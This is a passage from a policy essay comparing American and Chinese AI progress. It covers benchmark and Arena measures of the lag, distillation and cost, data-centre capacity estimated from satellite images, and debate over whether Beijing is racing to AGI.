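| The bomber and missile gaps | A real race but no Soviet lead | Most American agencies saw the missile error by September 1961 | A large American lead |
| Biological weapons after 1969 | No race, because the United States had stopped | Soviet officials continued to believe in one | A huge secret Soviet programme |
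| Precision weapons, 1970s and 1980s | An American lead | Soviet generals from the mid-1970s; their political leaders hardly at all | The Soviet Union could not build them in quantity |
| The Fifth Generation computer | A real Japanese effort that produced no lead | Foreign experts, in 1981 | Costly programmes that missed their main goals |

The table cannot show how often governments miss a lead, because almost every case in it was chosen for what made it famous. The cases are also not independent. France armed itself because of what had happened to Austria, and Stalin acted because of what had happened to Japan.

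The last column lists only what happened next. Historians can do little more than guess what would have happened if the government had recognised the lead sooner.

In at least half of the rows, somebody in the country understood the situation years before the government acted. The governments look careless partly because of hindsight. A large state employs people who between them predict almost everything, so a historian looking for an accurate warning will usually find one. Judging whether the government should have listened would also require counting the warnings that sounded just as convincing at the time and turned out to be wrong.

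## Whether a lead in AI can be measured

Anyone with an internet connection can test most Chinese AI models within days of their release, whereas an American attaché in Tokyo in 1938 had no way to test a Japanese fighter. Estimates of the gap still differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March, and that the gap had "effectively closed". Two months later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI had calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

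None of them got the arithmetic wrong. They measured different things and reported them in different units.

### A lead of 39 points

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Only the difference between two such scores means anything. If it is *d* points, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

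1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a difference of 39 points this comes to 0.556, so voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times in 100.

The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means very little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. For the same reason, a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, voters would still prefer Claude 56 percent of the time, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would grow to 8.4 percent.

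Stanford's conclusion may still be right, since 56 percent is a small lead. OpenAI's best model scored 1,481, which was closer to the Chinese model's score than to Anthropic's. But the lead in ability could be larger than the lead in votes. Any good model can handle many of the requests on Arena, and few users could tell which of two long proofs is correct. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high score partly reflects practice on the site. Companies can test variants there privately, and training on Arena data improves a model's results on similar tests.

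### Counting in months

CAISI gives models tasks with answers it can check. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It analysed the results with a method adapted from psychological testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

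1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

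Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it measures China's lag as the time since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the GPT-4 of March 2023. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops, so a three-year average is a poor guide to the current lag.

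Epoch AI's seven-month average used data up to December 2025. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores puts Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April, about five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher in November 2025.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Roughly,

lag in months = gap in points / points the leader gains per month.

An eight-point gap is a lag of eight months if the leader gains one point a month, and four months if it gains two. The lag can therefore halve without the follower getting any closer in ability. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

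The measured size of a lead also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. It found that open models lagged by an average of four months if catching up means being not significantly worse, and six months if it means scoring higher. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

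### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own published results for V4 Pro put the model level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of these results, so it had no reason to think DeepSeek had made them up. The difference between two months and eight came mainly from the choice of tests.

| CAISI's test | Subject | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
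| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | No | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model was within seven points on the three public tests but more than thirty points behind on the two that CAISI or others had kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were roughly four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

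The obvious explanation is that developers prepare for the tests they can see. They can train on similar tasks, and the test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Companies also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand.

But secrecy may not fully explain the gap, because CAISI's two private tests were also harder than the public ones. GPT-5.5 got everything right in the mathematics competition, so no rival could have fallen far behind it there. On the science questions, DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5, although their scores of 90 and 96 percent look close. To separate the effects of secrecy and difficulty, somebody would have to write private questions as easy as the public ones and see whether the gap remained.

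Private tests also have a drawback, because outsiders cannot rerun a test like PortBench to check its results. DeepSeek wants its model to look good, but a sceptical reader in Beijing could suspect CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, of wanting it to look bad.

### Copying, cost and open weights

A developer can train its model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions. This practice, called distillation, complicates any measure of who is ahead. In one sense it doesn't matter how a follower acquired an ability, since the Soviet bomb of 1949 worked even though spies had supplied the design. But a copied model may be good mainly at the kinds of task its developer copied, and a test of those tasks would then overstate its other abilities. The follower also depends on access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict, so a lag of four months today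 does not show how long the follower would take on its own.

Cost can make a follower stronger than its test scores suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to break into a simulated company network. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, such a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one American attempt, an attacker could therefore make about 71 with the Chinese model. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

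1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that succeeds only 5 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. Repeated attempts help only where the user can recognise a success and tolerate the failures, and they do not help with tasks the model cannot do at all.

The Chinese model is not always cheaper, though. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks but cost up to 41 percent more on the other two.

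Many estimates of China's lag in AI compare open models with closed ones. The two gaps are nearly the same, but not identical, because almost all leading Chinese models have been open and the best American ones closed. In March 2026 the best open model on Arena, the Chinese GLM-5, was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, while the best Chinese model overall was 39 points behind. A study of open models alone would have slightly overstated China's lag.

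In its own estimate of this kind, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on short cybersecurity tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and estimates of how far it was behind American models soon ranged from weeks to half a year. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a powerful Chinese model until early 2027. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of six to eight months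 no longer held. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

Both sides could point to test results. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. It scored 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5, The Decoder reported. That gap implies that voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. But K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

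Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found K3 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came second on the company's private test of long office tasks, although Chinese models usually do badly on private tests. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* By Epoch AI's rule, K3 was therefore about five weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

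K3's results in cybersecurity were much worse. The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

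The simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable American models completed it six or seven times.

These results were preliminary, and the institutes did not convert them into a lead in months. They also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so poorly. That seems plausible, because American models refuse many requests to write attacks, which would leave few such answers for a rival to copy.

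K3 was first at one kind of coding, a few weeks behind on a broad index, and far behind in hard mathematics and cybersecurity. Anyone who averages these results into one number must decide how much each skill matters. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, which is as fair as any other rule, but a general worried about cyberattacks and a company that sells website software would both want different weights.

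### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The most recent estimates disagree at least as much as those from the spring. On 9 October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent. They had put it at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May, and at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The latest fall followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily does not explain what the 3 percent is a percentage of, so the figure may have the same weakness as Stanford's.

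The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who thinks China went from two or three years behind to two or three months. But it includes a less favourable view from Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who said that Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, the skills that CAISI's harder tests emphasise.

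Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hurt Chinese developers. This was a forecast, so it does not contradict the 3 percent gap in October. If it proves right, it will suggest that part of the earlier catching up depended on American chips and models.

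### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates concern models that people outside the companies that built them could use. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lead of the leading closed developers, because they do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety or competition.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose American companies hold a new model for *u* months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for *c* months. Then

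true lag = public lag + *u* − *c*.

If the public lag were five months, and American companies waited four months to release their models while Chinese companies waited one, the true lag would be eight months. If both waited equally long, the public lag would equal the true lag. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either side waits.

Kimi K3, for example, came out five weeks after Fable 5. But AISI had already tested another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, in April and recorded one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Fortune's account implies that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos behind guardrails. If so, outside testers had seen those abilities about three months before K3 came out, and Anthropic must have had them for longer.

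Governments can also change the public lag. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted Mythos and Fable and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Any such delay makes the Chinese lag look smaller even if China has made no progress.

### Computing capacity

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a model, and more to run it for millions of users. The chips sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

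Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can use by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. A site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers do, so dividing by 1.3 gives the power for the computers alone. The analysts also need to know which chips are inside and how much computing each does per watt. Satellite images don't show this, so they rely on company statements and on what chips Huawei had available at the time.

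They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site had 170 megawatts of computing power and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, up from 19,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI had projected about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 from July.

Satellite images also help the analysts date the opening of each building. They look for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears on the fans. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear.

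The estimate can be wrong if the cooling towers serve half-empty rooms or if it is based on the wrong type of chip. Peak speed also does not account for memory and software, which affect how much useful work the chips do.

China has at least one larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is still only about 11 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Comparing single sites also cannot establish the totals for the two countries. Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September, according to its *AI data centers*.

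Chip production gives a broader comparison. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia. This doesn't compare the two countries either, since Nvidia sells to much of the world and Chinese companies also have foreign chips. But like the satellite images, it suggests that the United States is ahead.

The gap in capacity can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2's capacity is almost four doublings above Horinger's, or a little over two years of growth at that rate. By this rough measure, China's large sites are about two years behind, while its models are only months behind.

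In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also find that the leader varies by area. They rate China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models and ahead in energy, but find the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

The two gaps can differ so much partly because training a model uses only some of a company's chips. Efficient methods and distillation reduce that share further. A country with fewer chips can therefore produce a good model, but it cannot run as many copies or test as many ideas for the next one. If AI affects national power mainly through the amount of work it does, as Ding's argument about diffusion would suggest, capacity may be a better measure of the lead than any benchmark.

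Usage figures do not settle which country leads in AI. In the month to early October, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But anyone can run an open model, so much of the use of popular Chinese models may be on American chips.

### Is AI easier to watch than earlier technologies?

There is a good case that a lead in AI can be measured. When papers on fission vanished from the journals, Flerov could only infer that somebody was working on a bomb. But a government that wants to know about Kimi K3 can download it, test it repeatedly and compare it with last year's models. It can also use satellites to follow the construction of data centres. The American air force officers who believed that missiles were hidden in monasteries would have found it harder to hold such a belief about something they could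 test themselves.

Zhang says Chinese developers were once several years behind, but this evidence shows that they were not that far behind in released models in 2026. It also shows that they had not overtaken the American companies in every area, since K3 did much worse at mathematics and cybersecurity.

The other reading is that the visible part misleads because it is so easy to measure. Mahnken's finding that intelligence agencies track existing weapons better than new kinds applies to benchmarks too, since each one measures an ability somebody has already thought of. A test of today's skills might not reveal a new training method until it produced a model. Foreign testers could also lose access, as the American attachés did in Japan. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, testers would have to judge the companies by older ones.

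The second reading is more convincing for small differences. Deciding whether a lag is two months or eight depends on the choice of tests and on unreleased models, and more public benchmarks would not help much with either. Whether that difference matters depends on how soon a lead could become decisive.

Testers whom both countries trusted could produce better evidence by writing new questions, agreeing on the weights beforehand and giving every model the same budget, once in tokens and once in dollars. Companies could also let auditors record when an internal model first reached a given score, which would reveal *u* and *c*. For computing capacity, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future agreements. But images cannot show who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's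 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government would need something like banks' identity checks on customers to find that out.

The crackdown on distillation may provide a test sooner than any of these. If American companies stop the copying and Chinese models still keep pace on private tests through 2027, the small lag reflects what Chinese developers can do on their own. If the lag instead grows towards a year, much of the Chinese progress depended on copying.

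## Whether Washington and Beijing see the same race

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have both called for their countries to lead the world in AI, but they may not have the same contest in mind. People in Washington who talk about the race often mean a race to AGI, after which the winner might stay ahead for good. Chinese officials talk more about using AI in factories and hospitals than about AGI. Specialists on China disagree about how seriously to take the officials' remarks on AGI.

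### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for more than two thousand years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Eight weeks later China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and many writers have repeated the comparison.

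AlphaGo probably made the Chinese government hurry, but it did not start the government's interest in AI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* notes that AI first appeared in a national policy document in 2015, in a plan for spreading the internet through industry. That was before Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. The State Council is also unlikely to have written a national strategy in the eight weeks after Ke Jie's defeat.

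In October 2018, Xi held a Politburo study session on AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes him as calling AI a key lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition. So by then China's leader believed that AI mattered to national power, but he did not yet spend much on it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI, and the sceptic noted that the government's AI "megaproject" had cost only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

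### How Washington came to see a race

American defence specialists noticed the 2017 plan at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Three years later the commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

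The release of ChatGPT then convinced several of Biden's senior officials that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would dominate the others. Trump's officials still saw a race but disagreed about what winning it meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, who led AI policy, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology instead of Chinese.

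Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the race because it served their interests. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official eventually decided that this was just a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned them that too much regulation would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California safety bill made the same argument in 2024 on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's proposals to the Trump administration for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

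The examples prove that companies used the race to get what they wanted, but not that they made it up. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in it. The companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Nvidia says the United States wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic wants to keep the best chips out of China.

Some of the officials behind the 2022 controls had also formed their views before they had any commercial reason to hold them. One was Tarun Chhabra, who worked in Biden's White House and now runs national security policy at Anthropic. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most important thing the United States could control in the contest. Anthropic gains if its Chinese rivals cannot buy chips, so senators had reason to be careful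 with his evidence, but he had supported controls before he joined the company. Two of the institutes that shaped thinking in Biden's White House received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name and is also Transformer's main funder.

Whatever the companies' motives, the story can affect China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If enough of them lose the argument, an imagined race could become real, which is the danger Belfield and Ruhl warn about.

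### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, which had held American companies back without considering whether China would do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, argued the same month that R1 made export controls on chips even more important. Each man cited R1 in support of a policy he already favoured. R1 seems to have changed what people in Washington thought China could do much more than what they thought the government should do.

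American Affairs blames the surprise on complacency, saying that too many Americans believed Chinese companies could only copy, or could not make progress without the best chips. It also says that the press exaggerated DeepSeek's technical advances, and that many Americans have since settled into another comfortable belief, that Chinese models will always be a little worse and a lot cheaper. It points out that China became an industrial rival by selling goods that were good enough at very low prices.

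In China, R1 was mostly news about what Chinese companies could do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier, Li Qiang, and then Xi within a few weeks. Allen Zhu, a well-known investor who had called believers in AGI delusional a year earlier, said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten.

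ChinaTalk's sceptic was not convinced that the leadership had changed its mind. Hardware makers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD had the best seats at Xi's meeting. In its 2025 work report, which Liang had reportedly discussed with Li, the government promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but did not mention AGI. After weighing both sides, ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic.

### What Beijing is trying to do

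Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, as he writes in *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies have become very good at getting more out of each chip, for example by storing the numbers inside a model with fewer digits, which can halve the memory it needs. They give their models away so that developers everywhere will build on them. They are also putting AI into cars, phones and humanoid robots, where it helps to have nearby factories that can make the parts cheaply. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 essay in The Wire China, similarly contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

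Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, replied to this view a few weeks later. He argues that the Communist Party wants both breakthroughs and wide deployment, because deployment brings growth and public support while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. In his account, AGI has been on the party's agenda since 2017. The city of Beijing helped found an AGI institute in 2020 and published measures to promote AGI in 2023. Shanghai named subfields of AGI in April 2025.

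Much of this dispute is about how to translate one term. The Chinese for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot that can write poems and fix code. The Politburo called for its development in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. A couple of months later the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with AI for specialised tasks. When the industry ministry funded projects under this heading, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and wanted data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of about 100,000 chips.

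Johnson tends to choose the stronger meaning. Two of his examples are competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for "general artificial intelligence innovation application", which sound more like prizes for useful software. He also says that the State Council made AGI a goal of national planning in its "AI+" policy of August 2025, but according to Transformer, AGI does not appear in that document. The policy's main targets are for adoption, with AI meant to reach 70 percent of six key areas of the economy and society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

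The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence for Johnson's side. Its drafters called for exploring paths towards AGI and, in a separate sentence, for developing general-purpose large models. They presumably meant two different things, so the old translation no longer works. But "explore" is a cautious word compared with their instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications, and they left AGI out of the plan's summary.

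Both sides also cite Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, in which he admitted that China had shortcomings in basic theory and key technologies and told his colleagues to "face up to the gap". Chhabra reads this as a rare confession by a leader who is mobilising the country to overtake the United States. Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI, but a speech about a technology with so many uses can easily be read that way. The speech does establish that Xi knew a rival was ahead in AI and thought it mattered. He asked for self-reliance in chips and software, which China would want in almost any contest over AI, even one that wasn't about AGI.

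Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called it a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that today's best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Company heads in both countries make ambitious claims about AGI partly to attract investors, and their plans may differ from their government's.

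Spending is harder to fake than speeches. Alibaba's promise comes to about $17 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent about $78 billion in 2024. The four largest American technology companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. ChinaTalk's believer answered that China would build clusters as large as the American ones if export controls let it buy the chips. The sceptic replied that a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have concentrated its chips, but China scattered the more than one million AI chips it added in 2024 across many small, underused data centres.

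A more recent test is the H200, an Nvidia chip one step below the best. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell it to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese orders were still scarce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Leaders who expected the race to end in two or three years would surely have bought every chip they could get. China's leaders are behaving as if it will last much longer and depending on American suppliers is the greater risk.

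Johnson is therefore right that the Chinese government wants the most capable models as well as the most widely used ones, but he goes too far in putting AGI at the centre. American Affairs is closer to the truth in saying that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach and is letting companies, scientists and provinces try several. ChinaTalk suggested watching for a sudden concentration of chips and money in a few hands and a change in the tone of public statements, and by late 2026 that tone had changed slightly.

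### Automating research without saying so

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that listening for the right words may itself be a mistake. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* begins with the dominant theory at the leading American companies, that AGI will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI becomes good enough at programming and research to build a better AI, which builds a better one still. If that is right, the first company to start the process wins, and China's robots and cheap open models hardly matter.

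Many Chinese scientists also think that AI will improve itself, but they expect it to need a body. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, describes this process as a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen in the physical world, then give it hands and feet. It acts, observes the result, learns from any difference between what it predicted and what happened, and tries again. Physical actions take time, so this loop runs far more slowly than one made entirely of software.

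Chinese laboratories are also doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use their tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Chinese colleagues regard MiniMax as a purely commercial company with no interest in AGI. Neither organisation used the term recursive self-improvement. The institute described its work in terms of the government's adoption targets because the government was asking for adoption.

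Qian does not think they are hiding anything. A company that can automate its programming will do so to save money, whatever it believes about AGI. An American analyst who searches Chinese speeches for "AGI" will therefore miss some of the work that matters most according to the American theory. German radio engineers made a similar mistake in 1939, when they expected British radar to use the short waves they would have chosen themselves.

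Qian's examples weaken the common argument that China cannot be in a race to AGI because its leaders seldom mention it. They also weaken Johnson's method, because he too works mainly from official wording. But they do not prove that the Chinese laboratories are close to a runaway process. A hundred new designs are of little use unless some outperform the existing ones. Writing code is also only part of AI research, and choosing which experiments to run may be harder to automate.

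Qian also argues that both countries base their idea of AGI on what they already have. Americans, who have plenty of chips but fewer factories, imagine software that needs enormous computing power. The Chinese, who have factories but not enough chips, imagine something that learns by handling objects. If Qian is right, neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

That is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, long before anyone restricted China's access to chips. Google DeepMind also works on models of the physical world. Scarce chips may have made an old idea more popular in China.

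### American measures and Chinese models

American Affairs criticises Americans for judging the race by measures on which the United States does well: benchmarks for the best models, the size of data centres and forecasts of AGI. They seldom look at how widely each country uses AI. The article suggests that the Chinese state may have made a sincere judgement about where the benefits will come from, and that it may be right. This fits Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention.

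The charge is weaker now that American politicians have begun to worry about adoption. In September 2026 members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese models.

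Airbnb told the US lawmakers' investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, because the models are free to download. Sales figures, the usual measure of a foreign supplier's market share, would have shown almost none of this use.

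The chairmen found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. They also found that much of China's apparent progress came from extracting the abilities of American models. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and by the time Washington understood the danger, removing it would take years and cost billions of dollars.

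The history of Huawei does not quite fit that lesson. The chairmen mention that the House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying their equipment, and years passed before Congress paid to replace it. People in Washington had recognised the problem early but were slow to offer the carriers an affordable alternative. The report's recommendation to build American open models suggests that the chairmen know this.

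A downloaded model is also easier to replace than a network of radio masts. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, and a Chinese company cannot switch them off. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. This would inconvenience DoorDash, but it would be a national emergency only if thousands of companies had to replace models at once. The chairmen's more serious worry is that a model might behave badly in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

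### China's reaction to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a group of mostly American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first.

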